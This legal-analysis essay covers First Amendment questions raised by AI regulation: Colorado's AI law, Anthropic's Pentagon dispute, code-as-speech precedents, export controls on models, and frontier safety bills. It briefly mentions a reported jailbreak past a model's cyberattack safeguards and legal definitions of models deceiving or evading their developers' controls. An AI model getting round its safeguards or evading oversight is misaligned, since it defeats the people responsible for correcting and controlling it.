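President Trump had already criticised Colorado's law in an executive order of December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a judge or Congress to override Colorado's. Jenner & Block noted in May 2026 that the Commerce Department had not yet published its evaluation of state laws.

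On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law. The court agreed to the request, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

The Justice Department's complaint relied on equal protection, the constitutional rule against official discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the department's argument that developers can prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account. The department also objected to the diversity exemption. Relying on equal protection suits a federal government that has its own demands about model outputs, because a broad First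 Amendment ruling for xAI would also bind federal agencies.

The court then granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, HR Dive reports, and xAI was to file its next challenge within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new statute. A compromise bill, SB 26-189, proposed dropping the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and delaying the law's start until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). If the bill passed, xAI would have less to challenge, and a court might never decide whether the original duty restricted speech.

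### Anthropic refuses a contract term

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told the company to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".

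Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Both bans were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see how the department used the model.

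On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive computer systems. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

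### Did the government punish speech?

The government may not punish someone for protected speech, even with a measure it could lawfully have taken for another reason. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took action serious enough to deter such speech, and that the speech was a cause of that action. The government can win by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway.

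Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the increased risk. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling" in his announcement. Lin was not persuaded by the government's claim that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company security clearance. On 4 March,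 the day after the designation, the official who had written the memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

The appeals court, however, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and financial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), accepted that the company's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed it, but he found no causal connection between the two.

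Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes a passage in which Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons. The department kept negotiating throughout and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas thought even Hegseth's angry announcement was mostly about that refusal.

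The order of events is weaker evidence than this suggests. Amodei's final refusal was also a public criticism, so when Hegseth acted a day later, he could have been responding to either. The breadth of his response is better evidence of retaliation, because a buyer who only wanted different terms had no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion from the department's supply chain, and a contract dispute explains that exclusion more easily than it explains a boycott.

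The judges also disagreed about the security risk. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after the department has installed it. Katsas emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude beforehand, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

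The wording of the statutes explains some of the difference. The statute before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before Katsas covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". "Adversary" is hard to apply to an American supplier that had offered to help the department switch to a competitor. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought even the broader statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the First Amendment.

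On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It says the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court appears not to have decided on the request. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

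### Regulating, buying and punishing

The First Amendment limits a government most when it regulates, because regulations bind even companies that want nothing from the government. If Congress required every chatbot to avoid "woke" answers, the law would discriminate by viewpoint, and courts would almost certainly strike it down if they treated the answers as speech.

A government has much more freedom when it buys a model than when it regulates one. An agency that buys a chatbot to answer tax questions can specify what the answers should be. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that developers should not deliberately build into a model's answers. Contracts must let the government charge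 the supplier for removing a model that breaks these terms.

Colorado and the president both want to correct what they regard as bias in AI systems, but they disagree about what bias is. The president's order is easier to defend under the First Amendment because a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government.

A purchase condition can still be unconstitutional. Congress required groups that received money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme. By the same logic, an agency could specify how the chatbot it buys behaves, but not how the supplier's chatbot behaves for everyone else. In practice, a developer might change both because maintaining two versions costs more. Anthropic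 built separate models for national security customers, so a developer with large government contracts may be able to afford separate versions.

The government also can't freely use its contracts to punish critics. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher after a school board fired him for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Court weighed his interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools. In 1996 it extended this balancing test to contractors, in a case about a rubbish haulier who had criticised a Kansas county board. The test gives the government more leeway over employees and contractors than over ordinary citizens, because it relies on them to get work done.

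Lin held that the *Pickering* test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic, because telling private companies to stop dealing with each other is an exercise of sovereign power, not a choice of supplier. She added that the government would lose under the test anyway. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the department could do, but it doesn't explain why a civilian agency with no role in national security also had to stop using Claude.

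### Protecting safety limits and blocking safety laws

xAI's theory would help a developer that wanted to keep its own safety limits. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values, and has disabled it from helping to make biological weapons. If training a model is expressive, a law that required Anthropic to undo this would compel it to change its expression. An order to retrain Claude under the Defense Production Act would raise the same objection. Such an order would not leave Anthropic free to walk away, so the government could not defend it as a purchase.

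The same theory would help a developer that wanted no limits on its model. If a state required developers to take reasonable care that their models do not help anyone make a biological weapon, a developer could repeat xAI's complaint that the state was writing its views into the model. The state would have a stronger interest in preventing such weapons than Colorado has in fair lending, and it could narrow the rule to detailed help with weapons. But if the rule also led developers to block ordinary questions about viruses, a court could find that it restricted too much speech.

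If courts instead decide that a model's outputs are nobody's speech, legislators could more easily require safety limits, but a hostile administration could also more easily remove them. Lin's ruling would not prevent that, because it protected Anthropic's public statements about its limits and did not decide whether the limits themselves are expression. The department therefore remains free to choose a supplier without such limits, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers to choose from.

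## Encryption code, model weights and permission to publish

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so the release cannot be undone. A government worried about a dangerous model therefore has a reason to require permission before release, as some current bills would. If weights are expression, that requirement is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction US courts distrust most. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required licences to publish encryption programs.

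### Daniel Bernstein's encryption program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented a method of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. He called it Snuffle and described it in a paper and two computer programs. He submitted them to the State Department in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to "export" the programs or the paper.

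Publishing encryption code online counted as exporting it because foreigners could read it. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Its new rules exempted encryption code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk. Bernstein sued and won in the trial court. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it two to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

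Judge Betty Fletcher first considered whether the programs were expression. Bernstein had written them in source code, which programmers can read but other software must translate into object code before a computer can run it. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to share ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, because it is more exact than English and lets colleagues test a method.

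The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher objected that, on this argument, even "one drop" of function would cancel all protection. She predicted that computers would soon carry out spoken commands, and said this should not let the government license speech. Her reply is stronger today than it was in 1999, because people now routinely instruct computers in ordinary English.

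Fletcher then considered the test for a licence, which was only whether each export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. This left officials free to refuse almost anything. The government argued that its rules were general laws, not aimed at expression. The Supreme Court had earlier given building permit requirements as an example of such laws, because a city seldom has the chance to use a permit to punish a newspaper. Fletcher thought the encryption rules were different because cryptographers had to keep bringing their work to the same officials. Software sellers had said that this gave them a reason not to criticise the rules in public.

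The decision was narrower than people often assume. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, although *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says they held that it is not expression. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the majority's second vote, saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often just a tool. He suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case, according to Internet Library.

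On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew its earlier opinion. The rehearing did not take place. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. The opinion therefore binds no court, although judges still cite it and many programmers remember it as establishing that "code is speech".

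### Regulating what code does

Two other appeal courts soon agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but they gave governments more room to regulate it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the same encryption rules because he wanted to post programs that showed how computers work. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny, under which a judge could consider what the code does.

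The law professor Orin Kerr objected that people can learn about any object by examining it. The best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart, but this doesn't make padlocks speech. His objection works well against the broad rule in *Junger* but less well against *Bernstein*, which relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to discuss ideas.

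*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The defendant had posted its source code and object code, and a federal statute banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit said that whether code is speech depends on its audience. Commands to a computer are never speech, while messages to a program's user sometimes are. Code passed from one programmer to another is speech, even as object code, because a skilled reader can learn from it.

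The court still upheld the ban. The statute applied to the program because it could make a computer decrypt a DVD, and that ability was not speech. A government can therefore successfully defend a restriction on code even if the court treats code as expression, as long as the restriction is based on what the code makes a machine do.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law.

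Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. Its *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), filed at the Supreme Court, includes the full opinion. Judge Cheryl Krause accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with musical scores because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine act without communicating anything.

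Under her test, a court considers:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The challengers had relied on the Supreme Court's statement in *Sorrell* that creating and sharing information is speech, which is also Clearview AI's best argument. Krause called the statement dictum, meaning that the Court did not need it to decide the case, so it doesn't bind other courts. She thought the files might be more like aeronautical charts, which contain information but which courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass.

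She did not decide whether the files were speech. In their complaint, the challengers had grouped printer-ready designs with plain text files about gun laws, which the New Jersey statute does not restrict, and had barely explained what each kind of file did. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add details, and they had declined.

Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun control group, overstates the ruling by treating it as confirmation that states may restrict these files, since another publisher could bring the same challenge with a better complaint. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames the result on legal technicalities, which understates the importance of the new test. Under *Junger*, a publisher of source code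 can assume that the First Amendment applies, but in the Third Circuit it must now show that the particular code is expressive before the state has to justify a restriction.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the challengers have since asked the Supreme Court to hear it, arguing that other appeal courts consider what code does only later, when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The Court appears not to have acted on the petition by early December.

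### Are model weights like source code?

People often publish weights for the reasons Bernstein gave. Researchers examine each other's models, modify them and publish the results. In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla told the US government that export controls on published weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. Unlike encryption programs and pistol designs, language models also produce words. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) starts from the protection the Supreme Court gave editorial judgement in *Moody*. A developer could argue that its weights contain the results of thousands of editorial choices.

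Rozenshtein thinks the comparison between model weights and source code fails. A programmer can read a few lines of Python and see what they do, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. A computer produced those numbers, and their main use is to determine how another computer responds to an input. He accepts that scientific data can be just as unreadable and that the First Amendment may still protect it. But a seismograph's readings describe an earthquake, whereas people mostly use weights to run a model. Mark and Scher likewise expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

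The fact that people cannot read model weights is not enough to show that the weights fall outside free expression protection. A digital photograph is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and a government that banned the file would be banning the picture. Rozenshtein similarly concedes that a government could not ban the sale of video games, even though he thinks their object code is not speech. What people get when a computer uses the file matters more than whether they can read it. A photograph file displays a picture that somebody chose, while a language model's weights produce new text in reply to each user. The status of those weights therefore depends partly on whether the text is anyone's speech, which *Garcia* left open. Weights that only steer a drone would have a much weaker claim to protection.

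Rozenshtein allows two exceptions to his conclusion. The first is that a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. He considers this unlikely, since most people use models that run on a company's servers. But those models don't meet the needs of a reporter who can't send confidential documents to an AI company, or a scientist who needs to look inside the model. The second exception is a release meant as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply to the protest, but the government could still restrict the release for an important reason unrelated to the message.

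Kerr's padlock comparison is a problem for the scientists' claim, because examining a model mostly teaches them about that model. But in *Corley* the court protected object code that programmers shared to learn from, and under the Third Circuit's test courts also consider how people use code. Under either approach, a university that releases a small model with a paper explaining how to study it has a good claim, and a stronger one than a company that releases a model so that businesses can run it more cheaply.

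If the First Amendment covers model weights, *Junger* and *Corley* suggest intermediate scrutiny for a law that targets what the weights do. That approach works well for a model that can break into computer networks on its own, since the break-in harms people whether or not anyone reads the model's output. It works less well if the government fears that the model will explain how to make a poison. That harm comes from someone reading and using an answer, so a judge may find it hard to separate the model's function from the content of its words.

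### Commerce's order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 (which had been public for three days) and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

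The government was reacting to a reported jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that the company had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

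Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any requirement for a licence to release AI models. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, points out that this promise means little if officials can restrict any model after its release. On 26 June, Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5. Another developer released new models to a small group of partners that day at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

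The order resembled Bernstein's licence in its breadth and the freedom it gave officials. But Bernstein wanted to publish his program, while Anthropic kept its weights on its own servers and sold access to the model. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights themselves fit export law better than remote use does. A rule from the end of the Biden administration controlled some weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

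Export law also exempts software that is already widely available to the public. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, says this exception reflects First Amendment values. The exception should help a developer who publishes weights more than it helps Anthropic. Commerce could remove it for AI models, as it removed several exceptions for encryption in the 1990s, but it would then have to defend a rule much like the one in *Bernstein*.

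### Dean Ball's call for test cases

In response to the order, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, called that month for test cases to establish that frontier AI is protected expression. EFF, which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, says that limits on access to AI models raise the same speech concerns as the encryption controls, especially when officials impose those limits without clear standards.

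Besides Rozenshtein's argument about weights, another objection to this strategy is that the Commerce order was a poor test case. Judges generally avoid constitutional questions if they can decide a case on a statute, and Commerce's power to issue the order was doubtful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing mainly that the order exceeded what export control and emergency powers laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court with little to decide, and no ruling appears to have followed.

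Test cases can also leave publishers with less protection. Defense Distributed fought New Jersey for eight years and ended up with a legal test that is harder to meet for everyone who publishes code. Even a broad victory could block safety laws that developers themselves support. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

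A narrower case could avoid much of this. A researcher who wanted to publish a modest model and its weights could challenge a licence rule as Bernstein did, with evidence that colleagues use such files to exchange ideas. The court could hold that officials may not control this kind of publication unless their power has clear limits, and it would not have to decide that all AI is speech.

### What a licence for weights would need

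The limits come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It accepted that a state may sometimes review films in advance, but only if any delay is short and has a fixed limit, a court reviews the decision quickly, and the censor goes to court and proves that the film is unprotected.

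The encryption rules fell well short of this. The table compares them with a licence for weights that would have a better chance.

| | Encryption licence in *Bernstein* | Stronger licence for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal | "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", judged case by case | Specific dangerous abilities, with published tests for them |
| Deadline | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred an application to the President | A short fixed period, after which the developer may publish |
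| Court review | None | A prompt decision by a judge |
| Burden | On the applicant, who needed permission | On the government, which must sue and prove the danger |

The deadline would be the hardest part to get right, because testing a frontier model takes time. EFF describes a voluntary federal system in which companies submit models 30 days before release. A mandatory 30-day period might be defensible if the law required developers to submit their own test results at the start. But if the agency could repeatedly restart the period by asking for more tests, the limit would be as ineffective as the one in *Bernstein*.

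The government may not need to provide every *Freedman* safeguard. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks without requiring the city to go to court, because the rule did not depend on what people said there. A state could make the same argument for a licence that tests only whether a model can attack computer networks. If officials instead judge a model by its answers, the process is closer to film review and the full *Freedman* rules are more likely to apply, and a test for political bias would be even harder to defend.

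Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models would probably survive as an "administrative prior restraint" because its procedures protect developers. They expect much more trouble for a law that classifies AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That is hard to prove for a paper on training methods. Legislators would therefore be wise to leave papers and source code out of a licence for weights. They could also exempt small models, so that a student in Bernstein's position would not need to apply.

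Requiring a licence is easier to justify for publishing weights than for releasing a model that stays on its developer's servers. If published weights turn out to be dangerous, a court can punish the developer but can't recover the copies. Officials can still stop a server-based model after release, as the Commerce Department did within hours in June, so a court could find that making its developer wait for permission restricts more speech than necessary.

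## Frontier safety laws measured against these rulings

Legislators have proposed several rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, including a requirement for approval before release. California, New York and Illinois have passed milder laws, which mostly require developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. Members have recently proposed much stricter rules, but any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse.

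*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast their models improve.

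| Rule | Example | What it controls | Likely test in a US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 (state laws) | What developers publish about their safety policies | A commercial speech test for existing policies, perhaps strict scrutiny for opinions about risk |
| Confidential reports | SB 53, RAISE Act | What developers tell a regulator | Lenient for facts, perhaps strict for opinions |
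| Audits and evaluators | SAFE AI Act, FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Access to models and records | Lenient, except for published results |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act (proposed) | Releasing a model | The rules on prior restraint, if the First Amendment covers the model or its outputs |
| Limits on training | SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Computing power and growth in capabilities | Lenient or intermediate |
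| Bans on weapons instructions | Hypothetical | What a model's outputs say | Strict scrutiny if the outputs are speech, unless they aid a crime |

### Published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to reduce the risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the original FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups both with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related statutes.

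The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, so a free speech challenge would focus on the duty to publish it. States will argue that a framework is commercial speech because it describes a company's policies for its own product. Their argument is stronger because developers choose their own risk thresholds. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make a platform publish its existing terms of service.

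The developer's best reply is that a framework isn't really information for customers. Somebody choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for a company's policy on biological weapons. The public wants to read the framework because a model could harm people who never bought it, which makes the framework look more like part of a political debate than product information. The Ninth Circuit's November ruling against climate-risk reports supports this reply. A state could answer that some customers do need the information. For example, a bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has a commercial reason to ask whether the agent could escape its developer's control.

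If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have to show why the framework must be public. The state's best argument is that employees and outside researchers can catch a company breaking a promise only if they know what it promised. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve. Redaction makes the law less burdensome, but the state would have a weaker case for requiring publication of a framework with most of its details missing.

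A court could uphold part of such a law. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, so a court is most likely to strike down the requirement that a framework include predictions about catastrophe.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban is easy to defend when applied to claims made to sell a product, but harder when applied to a chief executive who tells a newspaper that fears of AI are exaggerated. The statute does, however, exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

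### Reports that only a regulator sees

States can avoid some of these problems by keeping reports confidential. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office under SB 53, and 72 hours to report one under the RAISE Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, the state definitions of an incident generally require actual harm but also include a model that deceives its developer to evade controls.

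Governments routinely collect facts confidentially, from tax returns to reports of aircraft faults. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the securities regulator, partly because only the regulator would see the report.

Confidentiality doesn't remove every First Amendment problem, though. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to disclose their major donors to the attorney general. The state had rarely used the lists to investigate fraud and had accidentally made many of them public. The children's safety reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were also confidential, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to write down their opinions.

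A report that somebody stole a model's weights should therefore be safe, since it gives the regulator a fact to act on. SB 53's requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally is more vulnerable. A developer would cite *NetChoice*. California could reply that the reports in that case assessed other people's speech, whereas these summaries cover what a machine can do, such as whether it can break into a power company's network, even if experts disagree about the answer.

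### Auditors and government evaluators

The July version of the FRONTIER Act required large developers to pay for an annual independent audit. It also required the largest developers to give a licensed verification organisation access to unredacted records at any time. The SAFE AI Act goes further by having government evaluators test models before anyone uses them, even inside the company. Advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation told Senate leaders in September that audits must be mandatory as well as independent (ARI (2026)).

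Because an inspection gives officials access to a company without restricting what it says, a developer might have a stronger claim under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, than under the First. To make a free speech claim, it would argue that training involves editorial choices, and that an official watching its engineers is like an official sitting in a newsroom. Editorial work is not immune from all inquiry. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let an army officer who was suing CBS for defamation question a producer about his editorial decisions. But a lawsuit over one broadcast is much less intrusive than a permanent official presence. Congress could more easily defend the evaluators' powers if it let them test only for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and barred them from examining a model's political answers.

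The July bill also required publication of a redacted audit report. A developer forced to post an auditor's criticisms on its own website could object that this was compelled speech, but it could not easily make that objection if the regulator published them in its own name.

The Trump administration has preferred an agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the agreement as nonbinding. A company that agrees freely has nothing to challenge, but the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech for them. A developer could rely on *Vullo* if officials threatened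 it with an export order to make it change its chatbot's answers, but its case would be much weaker if they made the threat only to get it to hire an auditor.

### Approval before release and emergency orders

If the First Amendment covers a model's weights or outputs, the MONITOR Act would need safeguards like those in *Freedman* and a clear standard for approval. The July FRONTIER Act contains a standard that would be risky in a licensing law. Under that bill, verification organisations would assess whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but release wouldn't depend on the answer. If a licence did, officials would be deciding how valuable a model's words are. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court refused to weigh the value of speech against its harm to society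 when deciding whether it is protected. A licence test that asked only whether a model gives substantial help with specified weapons would be easier to defend.

The government could instead let developers release models freely and intervene in an emergency. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a quick administrative hearing, and the developer could then go to court. *Freedman* would place more of the burden on the government than the bill does, because under the bill the order would take effect before a judge reviewed it and the developer would have to request the hearing. A court might accept this if the danger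 is truly imminent.

The July bill also made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that rule, Commerce would have found it much harder to issue an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A power this narrow should survive a First Amendment challenge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that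 the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. That objection is persuasive for published weights, because nobody can recall them once the danger is imminent.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in July, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Its defenders could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people used it for prostitution, a reason unrelated to the books. Shutting down a model for attacking computers would be similar, but shutting it down for its answers would not. Developers also cannot shut down copies of their weights on other people's computers, so a strict version of the duty would amount to a ban on publishing the weights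 of covered models.

### Limits on training

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing body, make developers set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model. It could also require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and ban superintelligence.

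A limit on computing power looks like an ordinary industrial rule because it applies regardless of what the model outputs. A developer's best precedent against it is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 each year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press, and a few newspapers within it, which gave the state a way to punish them. A cap on computing power for frontier developers would also restrict an essential input and affect only a handful of companies.

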